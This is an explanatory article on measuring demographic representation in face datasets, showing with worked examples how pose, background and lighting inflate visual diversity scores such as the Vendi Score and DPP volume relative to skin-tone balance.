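# How pose, background and lighting distort measures of demographic representation in face datasets

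## What demographic representation means and how it is measured

A face dataset is a collection of photographs that researchers and companies use to train and test software that finds, recognises or classifies faces. Its demographic representation is the share of its people, or of its images, that belongs to each group, such as women and men, age bands, or lighter and darker skin. Creators of such datasets often call them diverse, but the word can also refer to variety in pose, background and lighting. For example, one set of a thousand photographs might show people on beaches, in offices and under street lamps, some facing the camera and some turned away, nearly all with light skin. Another set of the same size might show people with skin from very light to very dark, all facing the camera against the same grey backdrop and under the same lamp. Software that compares the photographs simply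 as pictures may well rate the first set as more diverse.

A test set can vary widely in lighting and pose but include so few dark-skinned people that it reveals almost nothing about how well a face classifier works on them. This concern took hold after Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classify a face as female or male. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Gender Shades* also found that two existing test sets, both varied in pose, lighting and expression, consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. IJB-A, a US government benchmark whose makers had aimed for geographic diversity, was 79.6% lighter-skinned, and Adience, a set for gender classification, was 86.2%. To provide a more balanced set, Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits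 of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, with nearly fixed pose and constant light. The imbalance persists in other datasets. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, found darker tones under-represented in CelebA and VGGFace2, two widely used face datasets.

### Images, features and confounds

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. Software can compare these grids directly, but it usually first converts each image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Neural networks produce these vectors, which researchers also call embeddings, and so do older methods. Celis, Deshpande and colleagues (2016), in *How to be Fair and Diverse?*, described each image by how often 256 kinds of small local pattern occur in it. The resulting list does not show which patterns came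 from the face and which from the background.

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that raises concerns about unfair treatment. Auditors of face data often consider skin tone as well. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin tone to race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and because skin tone varies widely within each category. A nuisance factor is anything that changes a photograph without changing who is in it, such as head pose, background, lighting or the camera.

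A confound is a factor that changes a measure without changing the thing being measured. In medical imaging, the scanner is an example. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, asked a radiology resident what makes a collection of chest X-rays diverse, and the resident mainly pointed to the scanner. But the scanner is the hospital's equipment and doesn't show how varied its patients are. When the researchers added images from another scanner to the training data, their classifier fell into shortcut learning, relying on incidental cues instead of signs of disease.

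### Demographic diversity

Demographic diversity is how evenly a set spreads over groups. The usual measure is the Shannon entropy of the group shares, which some papers call combinatorial diversity. If there are *k* groups and group *i* has share $p_i$, then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i .$$

With logarithms to base 2, a 50/50 split has an entropy of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit, the maximum for two groups. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits, and a set with only one group has an entropy of zero.

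Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits turns it into an effective number of groups, which is easier to read: 2 for the even split and 1.38 for 90/10. Papers do not always make clear which version they print. Celis and colleagues define their index as the entropy and then give its best value as 2 for two groups and 4 for four, which are effective numbers. *Gender Shades* has counts that show how the formula behaves on real data, with "lighter" and "darker" each covering half of a six-step scale of skin types:

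| Dataset | Lighter-skinned people | Darker-skinned people | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Parliaments | 681 | 589 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| IJB-A | 398 | 102 | 0.73 | 1.66 |
| Adience | 1,892 | 302 | 0.58 | 1.49 |

IJB-A has almost four lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned one, yet its entropy across these two groups is 73% of the maximum. Entropy falls slowly at first as a dataset becomes less balanced, so a lopsided dataset can still have a fairly high score.

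Entropy also does not depend on how different the groups are. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses an older scheme that splits diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fill them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Entropy reflects only variety and balance. An even split between two skin tones scores 1 bit whether the tones are neighbours or the lightest and the darkest. Low entropy can mean either that groups are missing or that they are present but small, so *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023) has separate entries for richness (the number of groups present) and evenness.

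A demographic group's share of a dataset is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts people or images. The dataset that Matias and colleagues built holds 42,313 images of 3,564 people, and its demographic groups are more evenly balanced by number of people than by number of images.

Skin tone is continuous, so a scale is needed to divide it into groups. The Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types by its response to ultraviolet light, from Type I, which always burns, to Type VI, which never does. The Monk Skin Tone scale, which Google released in partnership with the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten steps of perceived tone, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The Individual Typology Angle is calculated from pixel colours as $\arctan\left((L^*-50)/b^*\right) \times 180/\pi$, where $L^*$ is lightness and $b^*$ is the position between blue and yellow. A higher angle means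 lighter skin. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), lighting, camera and background can shift the apparent tone in a photograph by more than one Monk step.

### Visual diversity

Visual diversity is how widely a set's images spread in feature space, whatever causes the spread. Celis and colleagues measure it as a volume, which is why papers also call it geometric diversity. Think of each feature vector as an arrow from a common point. Two arrows span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and *n* arrows span the *n*-dimensional counterpart. Arrows that point in nearly the same direction span only a sliver. If the matrix $D$ holds the vectors as its columns, the squared volume is a determinant:

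$$G(S) = \det(D^{\top} D).$$

The entries of $D^{\top}D$ are the dot products between every pair of images. For two vectors of length 1 with dot product *c*, the determinant is $1 - c^2$. It is 1 for two images with nothing in common (*c* = 0), 0.19 for two similar images with *c* = 0.9, and 0 for two copies of one image. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) and *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) take the square root of the determinant, which gives the volume.

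The volume is awkward to use as a score for a whole dataset. It falls to zero if the dataset contains a duplicate image, or if there are more images than numbers in each feature vector, because the vectors then cannot all point in independent directions. With the 256-number vectors of Celis and colleagues, any set of 257 images scores zero. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard add that volumes of different dimension cannot be compared, so the measure can only rank sets of equal size. It works better for choosing small, varied subsets, which is how Celis and colleagues used it.

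The Vendi Score avoids these problems. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a similarity between every pair of images, scaled so that each image has similarity 1 with itself. They put the similarities in an *n* × *n* matrix $K$, divide it by *n*, and take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which are never negative and add up to 1. The eigenvalues therefore behave like shares, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

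$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

The logarithm is natural this time. The score is the effective number of distinct images. It equals *n* if no two images have anything in common and 1 if all are the same. Two images with similarity 0.9 give eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, so they count as 1.22 images.

If similarity is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise, a set with 90 people in one group and 10 in the other has the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1. Its Vendi Score is 1.38, the same as the effective number of groups from before. Demographic diversity is thus a special case of the Vendi Score, and what the score measures depends on the similarity function. Friedman and Dieng illustrate the score with coloured shapes whose similarity is 1 if shape and colour both match, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If skin tone and background replace shape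 and colour, four photographs of one skin tone on four backgrounds score 2.93, and so do photographs of four skin tones on one background, though their demographic entropies are 0 and 2 bits respectively.

The similarity usually comes from feature vectors, and the choice of vector can reverse a ranking, so a Vendi Score reported without its feature vector is close to meaningless. Sourget and colleagues computed Vendi Scores for nine versions of a set of handwritten digits, some thinned, some thickened, some otherwise altered. With raw pixel values, the thinned digits scored highest (38.23) and the thickened ones lowest (13.89). With a feature vector that records edge directions, the thickened digits scored highest.

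### Three targets for a claim of representation

Whether these numbers are good or bad depends on the target, and people who call a dataset representative may have any of three targets in mind.

Demographic representation can mean that each group has an equal share of the dataset. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for this called the representation rate, which divides the size of a smaller group by that of a larger one and requires the result to meet a threshold, such as 0.8. At that threshold, a dataset of 1,000 men and women needs at least 445 women if women are the minority. By skin type, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark passes with a rate of 0.86, while IJB-A fails with 0.26.

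A dataset can also aim to mirror a population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call such a sample a miniature, which requires reference data such as a census. Lafargue and colleagues describe a diversity loss, $\Delta = 1 - \min_i (f'_i / f_i)$, where $f_i$ is the target share of group *i* and $f'_i$ is its actual share. The loss is 0 for a perfect match and close to 1 when some group is almost absent. A dataset split 90/10 between two groups has a loss of 0.8 if the target is 50/50, and 0 if the target population is also split 90/10. In their audit, they compared gender with an even split, but age and skin type with estimates of the real-world distribution.

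The remaining target is enough examples of every group, whatever its share, which Shahbazi and colleagues call coverage. With a threshold of 100, their 1,000-person dataset needs only 100 women, where equal shares called for 445. They cite rules of thumb between 20 and 50 for a minority subgroup. The threshold applies to combinations of attributes as well, and this is where datasets tend to fail. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023) has 50 as its example threshold. IJB-A's 102 darker-skinned people clear that easily, but darker-skinned women make up 4.4% of its 500 subjects, or 22 people. (A caption in *Gender Shades* gives the 4.4% to Adience, but the figure only adds up with IJB-A's totals.)

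The number of examples needed depends on the task. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which classifiers learned from sample points whether a spot in a picture was on a cat's body or in the background. When the experimenters removed the training points around an ear, the classifiers missed under 5% of cat points overall but as many as 54% at the ear. Removing a patch far from the cat's outline did little harm. Underrepresentation harms a group most where its cases differ from what the rest of the data would suggest.

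The targets can conflict. Shahbazi and colleagues report that the US population is about 75% White and 7% of Asian descent, so a miniature of it cannot have equal shares. Coverage is compatible with either target but can require a large sample, since getting 100 people from a 7% group takes a random sample of about 1,430. For an audit that compares error rates between groups, the head count probably matters more than the share, because the precision of each group's error rate depends on how many of its members are tested. A miniature is better for estimating the overall error rate in its population. There is no neutral default, and *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a paper on image generators, expressly leaves the "correct" target open.

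### Diversity as a claim

Many dataset papers skip these choices. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. Only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. In 48.5%, the evidence included a new model's performance, which may test the wrong thing, since a model can improve by learning a shortcut. Zhao and colleagues also object to treating size as diversity, as when the creators of a crowd-counting dataset said its many images brought more varied backgrounds and scenarios. Unsupported claims seem to be rarer than vague ones. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found unsupported claims of representativeness in 10 of 108 dataset papers from a 2021 conference track, though that track required authors to document their data.

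Zhao and colleagues sorted what dataset creators meant by diversity into five kinds. The most common, used for 58 datasets, was composition, which covers scene, background, viewpoint and pose. Variety in the people shown, including protected attributes and skin tone, accounted for 16. The creators of the travel set could therefore call it diverse in good faith, using the most common meaning.

Demographic representation can be measured using an approach from measurement theory in the social sciences, which is to define the property, choose indicators for it, and check that the indicators are reliable and valid. One check is for discriminant validity, which means that a measure should not vary with things unrelated to what it measures. This is easy to test for a face dataset. Photographing the same people again with a different pose, background or lighting should not change the measured diversity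 of their skin tones.

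## How varied photographs can hide uniform skin tones

New pictures of the same people against more varied backgrounds usually raise visual diversity scores without adding any new skin tones. A score built on feature vectors adds up every difference between two images, whatever caused it, so the factors that vary most contribute most to the total.

### Why background and pose outweigh skin tone

The simplest feature vector is the raw pixel values, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If facial skin fills a quarter of the frame, otherwise identical pictures of two people whose skin differs in brightness by 0.2 differ by 0.2² = 0.04 on a quarter of the pixels, a mean squared difference of 0.01. If the background fills half the frame, two pictures of the same person, one against a white wall (1.0) and one against a mid-grey wall (0.5), differ by 0.5² = 0.25 on half the pixels. The mean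 squared difference is then 0.125, or 12.5 times as much. A lamp that brightens the whole frame by 0.2 adds 0.04, four times the effect of the skin tones. The effect of turning the head is harder to quantify, but it moves the jaw, nose and hairline, so the software compares one person's cheek with another's ear, or with the wall.

I made up these proportions for illustration, but real images behave similarly. Friedman and Dieng computed Vendi Scores from pixel values for the categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object and animal. Aquarium fish, whose pictures vary in colour, brightness and orientation, had one of the highest scores. Cockroaches had one of the lowest, and the pictures in low-scoring categories share bright regions such as white backgrounds. The cockroach score probably depends as much on how people photograph cockroaches as on the insects themselves.

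The number of ways a factor can vary also affects the Vendi Score. When the similarity between two images is the dot product of their feature vectors, the score's eigenvalues are those of the features' covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the share of the total variation along one direction in feature space, and the score is high when many directions have a sizeable share. Backgrounds can differ in colour, texture, depth and the objects in them, and each of these can add directions. Skin tone varies mostly along one line from light to dark, so it may add little to the effective number of images even when it varies as much as possible.

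### A worked example

The effect is easiest to follow with three numbers per face, for skin tone, pose and background. The squared distance between two faces is the sum of the squared differences:

$$d^2 = (\Delta\,\text{skin})^2 + (\Delta\,\text{pose})^2 + (\Delta\,\text{background})^2 .$$

A common way to turn distance into similarity is $\exp(-d^2/2)$, which is 1 for identical faces and close to 0 for distant ones.

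Set A contains four light-skinned people with varied poses and backgrounds, at (0,0,0), (0,3,0), (0,0,3) and (0,3,3). Set B contains two light-skinned people at (0,0,0) and two dark-skinned people at (1,0,0), all with the same pose and background. With skin tone divided into two groups, A has a demographic entropy of 0 bits and B has 1 bit, the maximum.

In set A, two people who differ only in pose or only in background are at a squared distance of 9, so their similarity is exp(−4.5) = 0.011. Two who differ in both have a squared distance of 18 and a similarity of 0.0001. The similarity matrix is almost the identity matrix:

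$$K_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.011 & 0.011 & 0.0001\\ 0.011 & 1 & 0.0001 & 0.011\\ 0.011 & 0.0001 & 1 & 0.011\\ 0.0001 & 0.011 & 0.011 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing by 4 gives the eigenvalues 0.256, 0.250, 0.250 and 0.244. Their entropy is 1.386, and exp(1.386) = 4.00. A therefore scores about the same as a set of four completely different images.

In set B, people with the same skin tone have similarity 1, and people with different skin tones have similarity exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The eigenvalues are (1 + 0.607)/2 = 0.803, (1 − 0.607)/2 = 0.197, and two zeros. The entropy is 0.176 + 0.320 = 0.496, so the score is exp(0.496) = 1.64. Set A scores more than twice as high as set B, even though it has only one skin tone and set B has two.

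Shrinking pose and background tenfold turns the 3s in set A into 0.3s. The similarities rise to 0.956 and 0.914, and the eigenvalues become 0.956, 0.022, 0.022 and 0.0005. The entropy is 0.211 and the score falls to 1.24, below set B's.

The similarity function has to become less sensitive to the nuisance factors specifically. If skin tone differences also shrink tenfold, A still scores 1.24 while B falls to 1.02. A can score higher than B even when pose and background vary less than skin tone. The two tie when the pose and background differences are each about 0.54, roughly half the skin tone difference, because A differs in two factors and B in only one.

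A second problem is that differences in skin tone barely affect the score of a set that is already near the maximum. Set C has the same poses and backgrounds as A, but two of its four people are dark-skinned, at (1,0,3) and (1,3,3). Its score is 4.00, the same as A's to three decimal places, because the varied poses and backgrounds already make all four images count as distinct.

| Set | Demographic entropy (bits) | Vendi Score | Squared volume |
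|---|---|---|---|
| A: one skin tone, varied conditions | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| A with pose and background shrunk tenfold | 0 | 1.24 | 0.00005 |
| B: two skin tones, identical conditions | 1 | 1.64 | 0 |
| C: two skin tones, varied conditions | 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the determinant of the similarity matrix, which is the squared volume from the previous section. B ranks last on this measure no matter how much pose and background shrink, because it contains duplicates. A studio that photographs everyone the same way produces near-duplicates, so the volume is a particularly poor measure for its pictures.

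Real feature vectors have no separate entries for skin tone, pose and background, so an auditor cannot reduce the influence of pose and background directly. Cropping the face and filling in the background do this indirectly.

Removing people from a real dataset can even raise its score. Sourget and colleagues computed Vendi Scores for a set of 86,460 chest X-rays from two scanners, and for subsets with only one sex or one scanner. With pixel values as features, the full set scored 2.96 and the women alone 3.09. With features from Inception, a neural network trained to recognise everyday objects, the full set scored 5.24 and the images from one of the scanners 6.07. The other scanner's images scored only 3.96, so adding them probably gave a lot of weight to similar images. The full set scored highest only with the third kind of feature, which records edge directions. The score is calculated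 the same way for faces, and a rise after a dataset loses all its men is hard to read as a gain in representation.

### Picking images for visual diversity

A score that ignores skin tone does more harm when software uses it to choose images. Celis and colleagues tested this with a k-DPP (determinantal point process of size *k*), which draws a random subset of *k* images. The chance of drawing each subset is proportional to the squared volume spanned by its feature vectors. The k-DPP is therefore more likely to draw dissimilar images, and it never draws two with identical feature vectors.

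Suppose a k-DPP picks four people from a pool of eight. Four are the light-skinned people of set A, and the other four are dark-skinned people photographed in a single studio, who all have the vector (1,0,0). Because those four vectors are identical, the k-DPP can't pick more than one of the dark-skinned people. It picks one in 92% of draws and none in 8%, while a random draw would include two on average. The mean skin-tone entropy of its picks is 0.75 bits, against 0.89 for random picking.

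Celis and colleagues found the same ordering with real pictures, for gender instead of skin tone. They ran Google image searches for "Scientist Male", "Scientist Female", "Painter Male" and "Painter Female" and kept the top 200 images from each. The search term served as the label. From these they drew subsets in four ways, 100 times for each setting:

- **Random picking** gave every subset the same chance.
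- **k-DPP** favoured subsets with a large volume.
- **k_i-DPP** ran a separate k-DPP within each group, for a fixed number of images per group.
- **P-DPP**, their own method, also fixed the number of images per group, but favoured subsets whose volume was large as a whole.

In the first experiment they drew 20 to 100 images from the 400 images of scientists, half of which came from the search for women. Random picking gave significantly better gender balance than k-DPP. But random picking is already close to balanced when the pool is even: the effective number of groups in 20 random images averages about 1.95 out of a possible 2. A method can therefore do worse than random picking without producing a badly lopsided selection. The same experiment with painters gave very similar results.

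The gap is still informative, because a k-DPP avoids picking similar images. If the features had strongly separated men from women, its picks should have been more balanced than random ones. More likely, the pictures from one of the searches varied more in the features, so the k-DPP picked more of them. That variation may have come from pose or background, but it may also have come from clothing, equipment or the mix of photographs and drawings. Celis and colleagues did not isolate any of these factors or measure skin tone. Their experiment is good evidence that picking for visual diversity can reduce demographic diversity, but it only weakly indicates which nuisance factor causes this.

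P-DPP solves the problem by fixing the number of images from each group in advance. Given the counts $k_1, \ldots, k_p$ for the *p* groups, any subset that does not match them has probability zero, and the rest keep probabilities proportional to their squared volume. The sampling program starts with a high-volume subset that has the right counts, then repeatedly proposes swapping one chosen image for one outside the subset. It rejects any swap that breaks the counts, and it is more likely to accept the others the less they reduce the volume.

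For the images of scientists, P-DPP had perfect gender balance by construction, and its volume was not significantly different from that of the unconstrained k-DPP. k_i-DPP was equally balanced, but its volume was significantly smaller because it drew images of men and women separately, so an image of a man could resemble an image of a woman.

Two further experiments by Celis and colleagues show the limits of P-DPP. In the first, they pooled images of scientists and painters, fixed the counts for gender only, and measured balance over all four combinations of gender and profession. P-DPP was better balanced than the other methods but no longer reached the maximum. The constraint covers only the attributes someone has labelled, so a face dataset with fixed counts for sex could still end up with nearly uniform skin tones. In the second, they cut the share of men in the pool to as little as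 10% and drew 40 images. P-DPP was again the most balanced by a significant margin, but k-DPP had a significantly larger volume, since P-DPP had to take half its images from the small group of men.

Celis, Keswani and colleagues (2018), in *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization*, repeated the experiment on unbalanced pools with 200 repetitions and a slightly different feature vector. This time the volume of P-DPP was comparable to that of k-DPP, so the loss of visual diversity seems to be small. They also prove that, among all distributions that respect the group counts, P-DPP is the closest to the original k-DPP in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The counts can be equal for all groups or proportional to their shares of the pool, two of the targets from the previous section.

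Drawing exactly from a P-DPP is computationally intractable in general, so the paper offers a faster approximation. The algorithm picks an image from a group that still needs members, with probability proportional to the squared length of its vector. It then subtracts from every remaining vector the part that points in the same direction as the chosen one, and repeats. Images similar to those already chosen end up with short vectors and are unlikely to be selected. The method's guarantee requires each group to vary substantially in every direction in which the whole pool varies. The eight-person pool above fails this condition. Its dark-skinned members were all photographed in the same studio, so every subset with two of them has zero volume, and a P-DPP with two people per group could not select any subset.

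### Which dimensions a score counts

Auditors can avoid opaque feature vectors by measuring named properties of each face, but the result then depends on the list of properties. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity in Faces*, did this at IBM for about a million faces from photographs on Flickr. They computed 47 measurements per face, including distances and ratios between facial landmarks, symmetry, contrast, skin colour, age, gender and head pose. For each measurement they sorted the faces into classes and calculated, among other scores, Simpson's index:

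$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Like the exponential of entropy, this measure is an effective number of groups, but it gives more weight to large groups. Its value for a 90/10 split between two groups is 1.22. The table lists some of the results, each with its share of the maximum.

| Measurement | Classes | Simpson's index | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose width divided by nose height | 6 | 5.90 | 0.98 |
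| Skin colour (Individual Typology Angle) | 7 | 5.28 | 0.75 |
| Age, from annotators | 7 | 4.40 | 0.63 |
| Gender, from a classifier's score | 6 | 3.44 | 0.57 |
| Gender, from annotators | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Head pose | 3 | 1.22 | 0.41 |

Pose, a nuisance factor that would have dominated many datasets, scored lowest here because the researchers' program discarded any face turned more than slightly away from the camera. The remaining faces scored about the same as a 90/10 split. The low score is a good sign for comparing people under similar conditions, but a bad one for testing software on turned heads.

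The number of classes also limits how high a diversity score can be. Annotators' gender labels, split evenly between two classes, scored 2.00, while a classifier's confidence for the same attribute, divided into six classes, was uneven but scored 3.44. Merler and colleagues suggested that the higher score might indicate sub-classes of gender, but a simpler explanation is variation in the classifier's confidence. Comparing each score as a share of its maximum avoids part of this problem.

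Skin colour is one of the 47 measurements. Another 28 are facial distances, areas and ratios, nearly all of which scored close to 6. An average over all 47 would give skin colour a weight of about 2%, so a dataset with a single skin tone would score only slightly lower. Merler and colleagues avoided this by reporting the measurements separately, and they did not claim that every one should be as diverse as possible. Lighting probably accounts for some of the spread in the skin colour score, since the program computed it from photographs taken under uncontrolled light.

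### What face recognition vectors still encode

Face recognition networks such as ArcFace and FaceNet may avoid this problem because their training rewards them for ignoring differences in pose, background and lighting. They learn to give photographs of one person similar feature vectors and photographs of different people dissimilar ones. According to *Head Similarity* (2026), this training groups each person's vectors into a compact cluster, but the vectors get worse when the head turns far from the camera or something covers the face.

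Photographs of the same person form a compact cluster, but their embeddings still differ. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, measured distances on LFW, a standard set of web photographs of faces. One version of ArcFace had a mean distance of 0.290 between photographs of the same person and 0.996 between photographs of different people. On this scale, 0 means that two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 means that they have no similarity. Two photographs of one person at the mean distance would have a similarity of about 0.71 and a Vendi Score of about 1.5, so the second photograph would add about half as much to the score as a completely dissimilar one. For FaceNet, an older model with a different distance scale, the mean distance within a person was 49% of the distance between people, against 29% for that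 version of ArcFace.

Leroy and colleagues also tested which changes the vectors respond to. They used a face generator to make over 120,000 images of synthetic people, changing one attribute at a time and keeping the person the same. For each image, they recorded the direction in which a small change in the attribute moved the feature vector. The network responds consistently to an attribute if neighbouring vectors move in the same direction, and has largely learned to ignore it if the directions look random. All three models they tested were least sensitive to low-level properties such as contrast and illumination, and most sensitive to head angle and age.

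Switching to recognition vectors should therefore help more with lighting than with pose. However, the test used synthetic images and normalised every movement to the same length, so it measures how consistently the vectors respond to a head turn but not how far they move. Further training can reduce the sensitivity to pose, and of the kinds tested, training on images that varied only in head angle reduced it most.

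Older studies support this. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) cites work that recovered how far a head was turned or tilted from face recognition vectors, and other work that found viewpoint and illumination organised within them. Terhörst and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict 113 attributes from FaceNet and ArcFace vectors. It predicted 74 of them with over 90% accuracy on the half of the images where it was most confident. Hairstyle, glasses and make-up were among the easiest to predict, although recognition networks should ignore them. The dataset had too few usable examples of harsh lighting and outdoor scenes to give a meaningful result for either.

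A classifier can detect a signal that is small compared with the rest of the vector, so an attribute that is easy to predict may contribute little to the distances behind a diversity score. These experiments show that pose and lighting information is present in the vectors, but none of the studies here measured what share of a face dataset's Vendi Score it accounts for.

The vectors also contain demographic information. Leroy and colleagues found that images of men and women occupy clearly separate regions in both FaceNet and ArcFace, although neither network was trained with demographic labels. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEMPER* that this information is hard to remove because sex and ethnicity are properties of the person. A vector that reveals exactly who someone is must also carry them, so removing them reduces recognition accuracy. Pose and lighting are not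 properties of the person, so a better network could in principle discard them completely without losing accuracy.

ArcFace vectors would not measure demographic diversity either. Different people have nearly unrelated vectors, with an average similarity of about 0.004. With one photograph per person, and far fewer people than the 512 numbers in each vector, the Vendi Score is therefore close to the number of people. A hundred light-skinned people would score almost the same as fifty light-skinned and fifty dark-skinned people. Using recognition vectors makes the score depend less on backgrounds but more on the number of people.

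### Feature distance next to group balance

Dataset creators still report distances between feature vectors as diversity. *SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of about 150,000 synthetic images of some 15,000 invented people. The researchers measured what they call identity diversity as the average distance between each face's feature vector and its nearest neighbour. They separately reported balance across age, race and gender, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even spread. This divergence is the maximum possible entropy minus the dataset's entropy, so it is 0 for perfect balance and 0.37, using natural logarithms, for a 90/10 split between two groups.

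The two measures moved in opposite directions when they tested a general image generator, Flux.2, with 1,000 faces per condition:

| Method | Divergence from even groups (lower is more balanced) | Identity diversity (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.2, generic prompt | 0.891 | 0.257 |
| Flux.2, prompts cycling through demographic descriptions | 0.101 | 0.201 |
| The SynthFaces generator | 0.037 | 0.751 |

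Demographic prompts brought the groups almost nine times closer to an even split, but identity diversity fell by 22%. Anyone comparing only feature distances would have chosen the generic prompt, which produced by far the least balanced faces. The paper does not explain why diversity fell, but Flux.2 may draw much the same face each time it gets the same description. The SynthFaces generator did best on both measures, so a generator can produce faces that are both balanced and diverse.

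Nearest-neighbour distance also does not measure each group's share of the dataset. It depends only on how close each face is to the one most like it, so 1,000 distinct faces of one skin tone can score the same as 1,000 distinct faces spanning ten skin tones.

Selecting images for how they look can also upset the balance between groups, as happened with SynthFaces. The generator's first 28,000 or so faces were almost perfectly balanced by age, with a divergence of 0.0001. Karpukhin and colleagues then removed images with odd colours or visible defects, and faces that were too similar to others. The overly similar faces were mostly from combinations of age and race that had been rare in the generator's training data. After the filtering, the divergence for age was 0.12, while race and gender stayed close to even.

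## Detecting, cropping and aligning faces

Cropping and aligning the faces in a dataset removes many differences between photographs that have nothing to do with the people in them. A program finds each face, locates points on it such as the eyes, then moves, rotates and resizes the picture so that those points match a fixed template. Face recognition software does this routinely. The aligned pictures are easier for an auditor to compare, but any face the program can't find is left out of the count.

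### Fitting a face to a template

A face detector is usually a neural network that outputs a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each face it finds, together with a confidence score. The user sets a minimum score, and the program ignores boxes that score lower. The same network or another one then estimates the coordinates of facial landmarks, usually the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.

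The template lists where each landmark should end up. To get there the program uses a similarity transform, which can move, rotate and resize a picture but not stretch or bend it:

$$x' = sRx + t$$

Here $x$ is a position in the photograph, $x'$ the matching position in the aligned picture, $s$ the scale, $R$ a rotation and $t$ a shift. The transform has four unknowns: the scale, the angle and the two parts of the shift. Each landmark supplies two equations, so two landmarks determine the transform exactly. Five landmarks supply ten equations, which in practice no transform satisfies all at once. The program therefore chooses the transform with the smallest total squared distance between the moved landmarks and their template positions $y_i$:

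$$\min_{s,R,t} \sum_i \lVert sRx_i + t - y_i \rVert^2 .$$

This has a simple solution. Subtract the average landmark position from each landmark to get $(u_i, v_i)$, and do the same with the template to get $(p_i, q_i)$. Then

$$a = \frac{\sum_i (u_i p_i + v_i q_i)}{\sum_i (u_i^2 + v_i^2)}, \qquad b = \frac{\sum_i (u_i q_i - v_i p_i)}{\sum_i (u_i^2 + v_i^2)}, \qquad sR = \begin{pmatrix} a & -b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}.$$

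The scale is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, the angle has tangent $b/a$, and the shift moves the average landmark to the average template position.

Take a photograph with the eyes at (120, 80) and (180, 100), counting pixels from the top left corner. One eye is 60 pixels to the right of the other and 20 pixels lower. The tilt is arctan(20/60) = 18.4 degrees, and the eye distance is √(60² + 20²) = 63.2 pixels. A common template is 112 pixels square, the size that Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, used for seven open-source face recognition programs. Suppose that it puts the eyes at (38, 52) and (74, 52), which are level and 36 pixels apart. The program has to rotate the picture back by 18.4 degrees and shrink it by a factor of 36/63.2 = 0.569. The formulas give *a* = 0.54 and *b* = −0.18, so a pixel at (*x*, *y*) moves to

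$$x' = 0.54x + 0.18y - 41.2, \qquad y' = -0.18x + 0.54y + 30.4 .$$

Putting in the two eyes returns (38, 52) and (74, 52), as it should.

The finished crop covers a tilted square about 197 pixels wide in the original, roughly an eighth of the area of a 640 × 480 photograph. One corner of the square lies 28 pixels above the top edge of the photograph, so the program fills that triangle with a uniform colour, often black. A dataset with many faces near the edge of the frame will contain many such triangles, which can affect a feature vector like any other background.

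Errors in locating facial landmarks misalign the cropped face. If the eyes are 63 pixels apart, placing one eye 3 pixels too low rotates the face by 2.7 degrees. If they are 15 pixels apart, the same error rotates it by 11 degrees, so small faces end up less well aligned than large ones. Landmark finders also make larger errors on turned faces, so comparing their errors between demographic groups requires holding head pose and face size constant.

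### What alignment removes and what it leaves

Alignment removes differences in the face's position, size and tilt towards the shoulder, and cropping removes most of the background. Images still differ in lighting, facial expression and whether the head is turned left or right or tipped up or down.

Some background remains too. An adult's head is roughly 2.4 times as wide as the distance between the pupils, so it takes up about 86 of the 112 pixels across, leaving strips of about 13 pixels on either side. In the previous section's pixel example, the wall counted 12.5 times as much as the difference in skin tone. If a crop of the same pictures is 60% skin and 15% wall, skin contributes 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 and the wall 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, so the wall still counts about 1.6 times as much as the skin.

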